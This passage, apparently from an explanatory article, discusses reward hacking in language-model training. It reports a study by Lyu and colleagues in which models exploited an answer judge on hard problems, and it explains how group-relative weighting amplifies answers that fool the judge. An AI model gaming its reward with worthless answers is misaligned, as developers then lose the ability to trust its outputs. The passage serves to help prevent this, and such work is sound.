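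Rewarding real quality directly is better still where a program can check the result, as it can for many mathematics problems. Task difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on problems that the original model solved about 17% of the time, but not on those it solved about 76% of the time. The algorithm they used compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. An answer gets a weight of about 2.5 in training if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six. A worthless answer that fools the judge therefore has much more influence when honest attempts nearly always fail, so developers can reduce the risk of exploitation by choosing problems that the model can already solve fairly often.
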